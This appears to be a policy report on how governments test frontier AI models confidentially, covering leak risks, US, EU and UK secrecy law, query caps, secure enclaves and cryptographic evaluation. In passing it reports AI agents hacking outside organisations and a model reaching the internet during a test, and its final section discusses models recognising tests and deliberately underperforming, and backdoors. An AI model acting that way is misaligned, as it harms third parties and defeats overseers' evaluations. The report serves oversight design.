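A champion can learn more by hiring people from its rivals than from a government tester. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, where they learned how to train large models. An engineer from Larkfield would know which training data worked and which experiments failed, and AISI is not told either of these things. Clifford's plan openly recommended headhunting founders and their teams from abroad, and the British fund offers the companies it backs fast-track visas for such people.

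A country's own AI companies can also read published research, download open-weight models and, if they are willing to break a rival's terms, distil its models by training their own on the answers. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. No government tester is known to have contributed to that progress.

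This reply explains why a government might not bother to misuse its tests, but testing still provides some information that the other sources don't. A new recruit from Larkfield can't say how Heron compares with four other unreleased models, and a customer can't see how Heron behaves without safeguards. Testing can also provide information sooner. Distillation normally starts once a model is on sale, while Alderbrook's hint arrived a month earlier.

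Britain would also risk a lot by using this route. AISI depends on developers' consent, and a single proven leak to a British company could end its early access to every American model. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits for a new British biosecurity laboratory, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It would make little sense for Britain to endanger the access or the credits for a hint worth £2 million to Alderbrook. But the tester who passes on the hint may not weigh these risks, and the Commission has less to lose because it can demand access by law.

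### Separating testing from industrial policy

Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the people who test models apart from the people who support AI companies. In Britain, that would mean giving AISI and the fund different ministers and no shared staff, and requiring testers to wait before joining the fund. At present, the two are linked in some ways. The Treasury's October package gave AISI another £120 million and the fund another £60 million, and the fund's website lists AISI among the country's attractions for start-ups that work on AI safety.

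Separating the fund from AISI's testers makes it harder for the fund to tell whether a start-up's claims are true. If Alderbrook says its product can break into a company network, an AISI tester is one of the few officials who could check. The fund could ask AISI to test the product and report only on that. This would keep a tester who remembers Heron's transcripts out of the fund's investment meetings, but his judgement of Alderbrook would still draw on what he had seen Heron do.

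It would also do little about the people at the top of government. The new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office drives the government's whole AI strategy, so its members could reasonably ask for AISI's findings and for news about the fund's companies. A rule would have to set out which findings they may see and whether they may use those findings when deciding which companies to back.

The EU would find a full separation harder, since the AI Act gives the Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models. Moving that work to an independent agency would probably require changing the law. The Commission could still put its evaluators and the officials who promote European AI under different directors, and keep their files separate, before it first asks a developer for a model's weights.

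## What confidentiality law forbids and permits

Confidentiality law already applies to testers, while separating them from investors would be a policy choice. The law mostly limits what testers may disclose, and does much less to control how officials use the same knowledge inside government.

Four things that officials might know about Heron show the difference. Larkfield gives the testers a description of its filters, marked "secret" on every page. The testers measure Heron's 60% success rate on break-ins. One of them gets the impression that filters work better when they check whole conversations instead of single messages. The analyst's table ranks Heron first of five models at break-ins. No AI tester is publicly known to have faced charges for disclosing such information, so this account of the gaps is based on the wording of the law, not on known leaks.

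### The Trade Secrets Act

The main American rule is a criminal statute, Section 1905 of Title 18, usually called the Trade Secrets Act. The US Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose, without legal authority, business information they learned on the job. The statute covers trade secrets as well as a company's processes, operations, "style of work" and confidential statistics. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and must lose their jobs.

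The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984) that the Act applies to official decisions as well as leaks. An agency head who wanted to publish Larkfield's filter design would need legal authority, just as a junior tester would. An executive order may not provide that authority. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Court rejected disclosure rules that the Labor Department had based on an executive order, partly because Congress had never given the department power to release such information. The clause in Executive Order 14409 on sharing assessments with developers might therefore not make it lawful to share an assessment that revealed Larkfield's trade secrets.

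Prosecutors must also show that the employee knew the rules forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived manual. The tester who told an old friend that Heron was weak at ordinary programming could say he thought the remark was harmless gossip.

The Act names federal employees and people whom private companies lend to an agency under one exchange scheme, but not ordinary contractors. Congress filled that gap for pesticides with a separate penalty that covers contractors, but it has passed no equivalent for AI testing. A contractor who sold Larkfield's documents could still face theft charges like those brought against Linwei Ding. The Act's wording also suggests that it applies to people only while they work for the government, which would exclude the engineer who resigned in May.

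### Freedom of information requests

Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act's Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information that it obtained from someone outside the federal government. For decades, many courts treated commercial information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm.

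The US Supreme Court ended that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store took in food stamps. The trial judge thought the figures could help competitors, but not enough to count as substantial harm, and ordered their release. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, ruling that information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

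This makes it easier for Larkfield to keep its documents from a journalist or a rival, because the government no longer has to show how much their release would hurt. But the Court left open whether information stays confidential if a company hands it over without an assurance. That could matter for the customer lists that developers gave officials in June, before the federal framework was final. Exemption 4 was meant to cover such lists, according to a Senate report that the Court quoted, but the public doesn't know what officials had promised the developers by then.

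Exemption 4 permits an agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act usually does require it, because an agency can't release exempt trade secrets without some other legal authority.

### What Congress and other agencies can obtain

The exemptions don't apply to Congress. A committee can ask for Heron's full test report and issue a subpoena if the agency refuses, and courts have allowed agencies to give committees trade secrets. Agencies generally treat a request from a member of Congress acting without a committee's authority like a request from the public. Once a committee has the report, whether it stays secret depends largely on the committee's rules. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, even if they read out Larkfield's filter design.

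The Trade Secrets Act has no general exception for sharing with other agencies, so officials who share a secret need a legal basis or the owner's consent. Larkfield probably consented when it signed its testing agreement. Evaluators from other agencies are mostly federal employees, so the Act also forbids them to pass the secret on. But consent to share the filter design with an expert at the Energy Department doesn't settle what the expert may use it for.

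### When an agency can use one company's data to judge another

The *Monsanto* case dealt with the use of data as well as its disclosure. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Federal law let the EPA rely on such data when another company applied to register a similar product, so the second company could avoid much of the cost of testing even if it never saw Monsanto's data. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property without fair compensation, which the Constitution forbids.

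The Court agreed that trade secrets could be property. Whether the EPA had taken Monsanto's depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, which varied because the law had changed twice.

| Date of submission | Legal promise at the time | Could the EPA use the data for a rival's application? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | None about use or disclosure | Yes |
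| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | No disclosure of trade secrets, and no use for a rival without consent | Doing so could be a taking if Monsanto didn't get adequate compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | Exclusive use for ten years for new active ingredients; for other data, a rival had to offer payment for 15 years | Yes, on those terms |

For the earliest period, Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act. The Court replied that the Act did not guarantee confidentiality, and even less did it assure companies that the agency wouldn't use their data internally. It also found some evidence that using one applicant's data to consider another's application had been "widespread and well known". In this documented case, a regulator used one company's secrets in a way that helped its competitors, and much of that use was lawful.

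Something similar could happen in AI testing. Suppose officials spend 12 weeks establishing that Larkfield's filter design works. A rival then submits much the same design, and they approve it as a safeguard in two weeks because they already know it is sound. The rival saves ten weeks, although nobody has told it anything about Heron. Under the Court's reasoning, Larkfield's legal position would depend mainly on whether the government had promised to use the results only to judge Heron. A promise not to disclose them would probably not be enough.

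CAISI's agreements are unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether they contain such a promise. But a developer that signed knowing NIST's broad purposes for the testing would find it hard to argue that it expected a narrower use.

Executive Order 14409, as published in the Federal Register, requires "appropriate" protections but gives developers no right to enforce them. In a note on Mondaq, a law firm advises developers to find out before they join what they would have to share and who would receive it.

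### The European Union's powers and duties

Europe relies more on statute. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU, or to check whether a developer is following the rules when the information the office has requested is insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A demand for access must state its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but the Commission can ask for as much as the developer's own employees have.

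The matching duty in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, as originally worded, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must delete it as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Commission obtained Heron's transcripts to check its filters, it would have to delete them after that check and couldn't keep them in case they became useful for comparing models.

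*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which the most sensitive information goes to the smallest audiences, who must keep it confidential. The Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. AISI might not qualify, because it is a research body with no regulatory powers. The Act also preserves the authorities' power to exchange information and issue warnings, so a dangerous jailbreak in Heron could become known across Europe.

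Outside experts must commit to confidentiality and maintain proper security, and the Commission can dismiss any who don't. The professional secrecy rule in the EU's founding treaties also binds them, even after their appointments end. As written, that rule is clearer than the American position on former employees.

A rival's advisers can sometimes see a developer's documents. A company that the Commission is preparing to fine has a right to see the case file, which might include documents from its competitors. The company gets versions with the secrets removed. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see the full documents, but they may use them only for the case and related proceedings. The rules don't forbid these advisers from later joining the company or a competitor, but the Commission must be notified if one does so within three years of the investigation's end.

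Developers must defend their secrecy claims in such a case. The Commission can ask Larkfield to identify each secret, justify the claim and supply a version with the secret removed. If Larkfield doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, Larkfield has one week to object, and the Commission can disclose the material a week or more after a reasoned decision. A company that voluntarily gives the Commission documents for a case also agrees that others may see them under these rules.

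### How the EU has used its powers since August

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered security against theft and how much access developers give outside evaluators (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). A full answer from Anthropic might therefore describe the access it gives AISI and CAISI.

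Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

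These demands for documents and answers use a different power from the one in Article 92. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission's contact with the two companies as questioning. By early December, no one had reported an Article 92 evaluation or a leak of the answers. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but if the formal answers also prove insufficient, it will have one of its two grounds for demanding access to a model.

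### Britain's exemptions and contracts

No Act of Parliament sets out AISI's powers or imposes a special duty of secrecy on its staff. AISI relies on contracts with developers and on the general law of confidence, which forbids anyone who receives information in confidence from using it for an unauthorised purpose. That gives Larkfield better protection against misuse than the Trade Secrets Act does, at least in principle. But the protection depends largely on which purposes the unpublished contract allows, and the Counter-Terrorism Act's exception for the intelligence services still applies.

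AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to it, and it can't promise a developer to ignore that law. Four exemptions are the most relevant:

| Section | What it covers | Must officials weigh the public interest in disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about GCHQ and other security bodies | No |
| 24 | Information withheld to protect national security | Yes |
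| 41 | Information that someone else supplied in confidence | Not as a separate test, but it can defeat a claim of confidence |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would probably harm commercial interests | Yes |

The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly covers subjects such as defence, intelligence and international relations. A civil servant who leaked Heron's price plans would probably break his contract and the civil service's rules, but not that Act.

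### Four pieces of knowledge about Heron

Applied to the four items, these laws give the best protection to the filter document and the worst to the tester's impression.

| Item | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document marked secret | Strong | Strong if Larkfield can justify the marking | Strong |
| Test score | Uncertain unless classified | Strong until it becomes public | Depends on the contract and the public interest |
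| General impression | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Ranking of five developers | Uncertain unless classified | Strong against disclosure, weaker against internal use | Depends on the contracts and the public interest |

Marking the filter document "secret" helps to show that Larkfield expected confidentiality, but it doesn't make the contents secret. If Larkfield had described the same design at a conference, the marking would not protect it in any of the three places. The marking also gives little protection against an American official who has legitimate access to the document and uses it to judge a rival's filters.

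The score is harder to classify because the testers produced it by running Heron, and Larkfield didn't supply it. Exemption 4 covers information "obtained from a person", and in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to the Federal Reserve's records of its own emergency loans. A court might treat a test score the same way, though Larkfield could reply that the score reveals something about the model it supplied. The British exemption for information supplied in confidence raises the same problem, so AISI would probably have to show that releasing the score would harm Larkfield's business and that secrecy served the public better. Article 78 is broader because it protects information that authorities obtain in the course of their work.

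Classification avoids this problem in the United States, and the NSA's benchmarking under the executive order is classified. But officials classify information to protect the country, so if they decided that publishing Heron's score would frighten an adversary, they could declassify it. Larkfield would then have to rely on the weaker commercial rules.

The tester's impression about filters may never be recorded, in which case a freedom of information request can't reach it. If he told a rival that Larkfield's filters checked whole conversations, he would be disclosing a fact about Larkfield and could break the law in any of the three places. If he said only that this kind of filter tends to work, it would be hard to prove that he was revealing a secret rather than giving a professional opinion. English courts generally let people take their skill and general knowledge to a new job. The same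 problem can arise within one office. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser works on both model testing and AI innovation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. He must keep developers' secrets, but he can't easily forget which methods he has seen succeed.

The ranking combines information about five companies, and none of them supplied it. Removing the names might not protect the companies, because Larkfield could recognise its own score and then see how far behind the others were. In a European fining case, the Commission could usually treat the ranking as an internal document and refuse to show it to the accused company, unless the Commission needed it to prove its case. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act would probably forbid an official from sending the ranking to one of the five developers without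 legal authority. The Act wouldn't stop the official from using the ranking, without disclosing it, to draft export limits on Heron because Heron came first.

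## Technical and procedural limits on what testers learn

Larkfield and the government can arrange the test so that fewer people learn how Heron's filters work. Such limits matter because no law can make a tester forget what they have learned. Most of these limits also make the test worse, because the details that would help a rival are often the ones a tester needs to explain a result.

### Where the test runs

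If Larkfield mainly fears that testers will take documents or transcripts with them, it can have them work at its offices. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards from other industries, such as on-site document rooms, escorts and a ban on wireless connections for visitors' devices. A company can also give visitors accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what the job requires, and record every file they open.

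Larkfield would then see everything the testers did, including the questions they asked. The testers would also have trouble repeating a test once their accounts expired. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same model version important for checking results independently.

An isolated government facility, by contrast, hides the questions from Larkfield. If it has no internet connection, it also prevents incidents like the one in July, when models in AISI's tests acted against real people online, but the testers then can't measure how well Heron researches a target on the web. Larkfield's engineers can't see when someone has set Heron up wrongly, and the weights may have to move to the facility, which is what developers most want to avoid.

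### Limits on the model's answers

Full log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, so Larkfield might withhold them. The testers would then have to go back to counting answers, which is less exact. If Heron picks the dangerous answer 7% of the time, 1,000 queries will usually give an estimate between 5.4% and 8.6%. Testers also need the probabilities to calculate some standard measures, such as the Brier score, which shows how far a model's stated confidence was from the truth.

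Rounding the scores takes less information away from testers. A log-probability of −2.66 rounded to one decimal place becomes −2.7, which corresponds to 6.7% instead of 7%. The rounding errors make the pattern that reveals the width harder to detect, though someone could partly compensate by collecting more answers. Returning scores only for the four answer letters is safer, but it works only for multiple-choice questions.

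Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, suggest giving evaluators the log-probabilities and covering the risk with a legal agreement. They also say software might detect the systematic queries an extraction attack needs. It would miss someone who worked out the model's width from the saved transcripts of an ordinary test.

A cap on the number of queries slows both distillation and attacks that reveal the architecture. A limit of 50,000 would have stopped the 2024 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, but it would not stop an analyst with full log-probabilities, who needs only a few thousand answers. The cap also makes testers more likely to miss rare behaviour. If Heron does something dangerous once in 10,000 attempts, testers have a 39% chance of seeing it in 5,000 queries and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance.

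### Transcripts and teams

Deleting transcripts after a test protects Larkfield from later theft and from officials who find a new use for them, but it also destroys evidence. AISI could search 40,000 old transcripts after its July incident only because it had kept them. In August, Anthropic discovered that one of its models had reached the internet during a test in January. A six-month deletion rule would have erased the record before August.

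As a compromise, Larkfield and the testers could encrypt the transcripts with a key split between them, so that neither could open the files alone. But Larkfield could then obstruct an investigation by withholding its half of the key, so the agreement would have to name someone who could overrule Larkfield.

Deleting data doesn't affect what testers remember. To keep testers from carrying know-how from one developer to another, an agency could give each developer its own team. With 20 testers and five developers, each team would have four people. If only three of the 20 were biologists, at least two teams would have none. A team that found a jailbreak on one developer's model also couldn't try it on the other four models. Even with separate teams, someone in charge would probably see all five sets of results.

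A developer can also answer a question without handing over the document behind it. Charnock and colleagues give the example of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings. METR did not see the internal reports, so it had to rely on OpenAI's assurance.

### How much a report can disclose

Testers can similarly restrict their own reports by telling other officials only whether Heron crossed a threshold. A report with N possible contents can disclose at most log₂ N bits of information.

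| Report on Heron | Possible contents | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail result | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four pass-or-fail results | 2⁴ = 16 | 4 bits |
| One score out of 100 questions | 101 (0 to 100) | 6.66 bits |
| Result for each of 100 questions | 2¹⁰⁰ | 100 bits |

A report conveys the maximum amount of information only if the reader considers all its possible contents equally likely. If an official is already 95% sure that Heron will pass, a pass-or-fail result conveys about 0.29 bits on average.

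Each further report also increases the most that officials can learn. Suppose Heron scored 60, and an official can ask only pass-or-fail questions but can choose the threshold each time. He asks whether Heron scored at least 51 (yes), 76 (no), 63 (no), 57 (yes), 60 (yes) and 61 (no). These six answers tell him the exact score, and seven would be enough for any score from 0 to 100. A threshold therefore protects Larkfield only if the two sides fix it in advance and limit how often officials can ask.

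However, the number of bits doesn't measure what the information is worth. In the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to train a model to attack networks, a single "yes" to whether a rival's model could do this turned a plan the managers would have dropped into one with an expected profit of $50 million. A hundred bits of results on ordinary arithmetic questions might be worth nothing to those managers.

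Question-by-question results can be more useful to an attacker than a report of only whether a model crossed a threshold, because the attacker wants to know which trick worked. A threshold report therefore hides methods and specific weaknesses better than it hides that something is possible. If Heron's result makes it a covered frontier model, the trusted partners may be able to infer that it crossed the threshold even if they aren't told.

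Threshold reports also don't show how close a result was. A model that would succeed on half of a very large set of tasks could easily score 47 on one sample of 100 and 53 on another. With a threshold of 50, chance would decide whether officials saw "pass" or "fail", and the report wouldn't show this. Officials also couldn't tell whether Heron failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool broke halfway through the test.

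### The mutual-privacy problem

Most of these measures protect the developer. Bucknall and colleagues argue that a good test also has to protect the evaluator, and they define the problem with sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem if the two overlap:

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅

P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets with the roles reversed. If they overlap too, the problem is mutual.

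Heron's filter design belongs to the first overlap, because Larkfield wants to hide it and the testers need it to look for weaknesses. The second overlap is less obvious. Larkfield wants assurance that the testers are staying within the agreed limits and guarding its secrets, and the easiest way to get it is to watch what they do. This reveals the government's questions, even though Larkfield doesn't need to read them.

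Bucknall and colleagues find that current practice largely neglects the evaluator's confidentiality. Tests usually run through an interface on the developer's servers, so the developer can record everything. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise not to store their queries, but it is unclear whether this covers outside evaluations or whether anyone could verify it. The creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully private puzzles away from the company's servers.

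A company that knows enough about a test can pass it without performing as well in normal use. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, software in some Volkswagen cars recognised the official emissions test from clues such as speed and steering-wheel position, and ran the emission controls properly only then. An AI developer might not need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout. Test questions can also get into a model's training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of benchmark questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

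Bucknall and colleagues consider two objections to keeping tests secret. The first is that the public can't judge the quality of a secret test. They reply that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. The second is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators. After METR (then called ARC) audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more worrying behaviour had it known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and accept that they will sometimes rediscover what the developer already knows.

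Preventing testers and developers from discussing their methods could make tests of safeguards less useful. Anthropic described "frequent technical deep-dives" with CAISI and AISI during the work that led it to restructure its safeguards. Without those discussions, the testers might still have found the jailbreak, but the engineers would have had a harder time understanding it.

Another option is a neutral intermediary that sees both sides' secrets and tells each side only what it needs to know. Developers would have to give up some control, and the secrets could be stolen from one more organisation.

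### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave uses a computer chip to do much of the intermediary's job. The manufacturer gives the chip secret numbers that even the computer's owner cannot read. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also signs a hash, a short fingerprint of the software the enclave is running. Anyone who has inspected a copy of the software can compare its hash with the signed one to check that the enclave is running the same software, a process known as attestation.

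A test of Heron could then go as follows:

1. Larkfield and the testers agree on the software and inspect it.
2. One of them rents a computer and starts the enclave. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side checks the signed fingerprint.
4. Larkfield sends Heron's weights in encrypted form, and the testers send their questions the same way.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory.

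The first step is difficult because the software can contain secrets. Larkfield doesn't want the testers to read the code that runs Heron, and the testers worry that hidden code could leak their questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as adding tables of numbers, which cannot send data out of the enclave.

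Both sides must trust the chip that runs an enclave, though they don't have to trust each other completely. The computer's owner and the chip's manufacturer could defeat the protection by working together. Researchers have also broken the protection of some enclaves, for example by manipulating how the computer addresses its memory. No leak from an AI evaluation in an enclave is publicly known.

### Pilots from 2024 to 2026

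A 2023 forerunner tested access to data rather than to a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) reports that outside researchers studied private viewing data from Dailymotion, a French video platform, without seeing the data itself.

In 2024, AISI and Anthropic tried an enclave with help from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the privacy software PySyft. They used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for their real secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on and approving the computation. The testers could also see the model's full architecture, which would have been a serious leak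 if the model had been secret.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that releases a single combined result. It also lets users check later that the model answering them is the one the auditors tested, which ordinary testing does not allow. The prototype's enclave had no graphics chip, so the researchers had to use a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second and scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 202 tokens a second and 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip.

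Schnabl and colleagues report that processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a graphics chip, $2.61 on an ordinary processor and $5.80 in the enclave. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's figure of 21.7 times appears to leave out the enclave and compare only the ordinary processor with the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave that includes a graphics chip to reduce the overhead to about five times.

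On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) recommends the method especially for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Two evaluators examined Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed Google model. AVERI, a non-profit institute, used prompts that no model had ever processed, supplied by the benchmarking organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the country's context, so a government tester has already used the method on a commercial model.

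According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the answers. But AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers, so they could learn as much from them as in an ordinary black-box test. An enclave keeps testers from gaining insight into a model's capabilities only if both sides agree that it will release only a score, as it did in the 2025 prototype.

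The evaluators also had to rely heavily on trusting Google with their questions, because Google developed the model, owned the computers and ran the service that signed and verified the attestation. Running the model using only open-source functions would have taken Google a lot of engineering work, so AVERI agreed to a set-up in which some code remained closed to inspection. Using a third company's cloud, as the 2024 pilot did with Microsoft's, would reduce the dependence on the developer, but a developer with real secrets would have to be willing to send its weights there.

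Computing overhead is a smaller problem. Trask and colleagues put it below 5%, citing the chip's manufacturer, NVIDIA, rather than a measurement from the 2026 pilot. Model size is a harder problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but a model with two trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the timing of the exchanges could reveal something about the model's design, though this leak is still hypothetical.

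CAISI is also working on these methods. In March, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement covering tests in which the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a working service that can test medical AI models on hospitals' patient data without exposing either the data or the model's code.

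### Cryptographic methods

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018) proposed using secure multi-party computation, which doesn't require a trusted chip, to calculate a model's score without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Each side splits its secret numbers into shares that look random. Larkfield might split a weight of 7 into 12 and −5, keep the first and send the second to the testers, who can't work out the 7 from the −5. The two sides can add secret numbers by each adding the shares it holds, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them, and a large language model needs billions of multiplications for every token.

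This makes the method extremely slow. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and most tests of the method have used much smaller models. Heron's 2,000 break-in attempts might produce 100,000 outputs of 200 tokens each, or 20 million tokens. At that speed, generating them one after another would take about 190 years. By comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which enclaves added less than 7% overhead.

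Multi-party computation can also disclose a model's design. *TRUCE* (2024), a proposal for private benchmarks, notes that such systems assume everyone knows the architecture. Larkfield would protect Heron's weights but reveal its width and number of layers, without any attack on the model.

Zero-knowledge proofs let a tester verify which model produced an answer without seeing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. It then attaches to each answer a proof that the model with those weights produced the answer. A tester could use the proofs to check that Larkfield had not substituted a weaker version of Heron for the test. The proofs don't hide the tester's questions from Larkfield, which has to run Heron on them.

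Proofs have been slow to produce but are getting faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites an earlier estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days, plus 23 days for the commitments. That estimate assumes the work is repeated for every token, whereas newer systems prove a whole answer at once. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists one that handles 86 to 174 tokens a minute for models with fewer than 300 million parameters, and another, from the company Attestable, that reaches 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion. At that speed, a 2,000-token answer would take about 38 seconds. The systems offer different levels of security, so their speeds aren't directly comparable.

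A faster method of proving inference would give testers more information about the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) cuts the developer's proving time for a model with 7 billion parameters from several minutes to a few milliseconds, by relying on weaker assumptions than full cryptographic proofs do. But its proofs contain some of the model's activations, which testers with only black-box access would not otherwise see.

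### Surprising results and models that recognise a test

Suppose Heron solves 60% of break-in tasks in Larkfield's own tests but only 12% in the government's enclave, which releases only the score. A tool may have broken, Heron may have refused many of the tasks, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. Testers might find the cause within an hour if they had the reasoning traces, but they can't identify it from the score alone.

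*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that keeping test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to do badly, or behave safely, on specific tasks. Secrecy offers much less protection if the model itself can tell a test from real use. Testers may have to look inside the model to detect whether it acts differently when tested. Charnock and colleagues say white-box access has worked best for finding such behaviour in open models, while black-box methods have been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change what a model does.

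Some of that inspection could happen inside an enclave, where the testers would submit a program that examines Heron's activations and releases only a summary. Such a program can check only for signs that its programmers anticipated, whereas a person reading a transcript may notice something nobody expected.

Larkfield and the testers could also agree beforehand on when to open the records. For example, two named testers might be allowed to read the transcripts of 20 randomly chosen failed attempts at Larkfield's office if the gap exceeded 20 points. If a tenth of the failures had the same cause, the testers would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one example, and the other 1,980 transcripts would stay sealed. But anyone who noticed the two testers arriving at the office could guess that Heron's result was a surprise.
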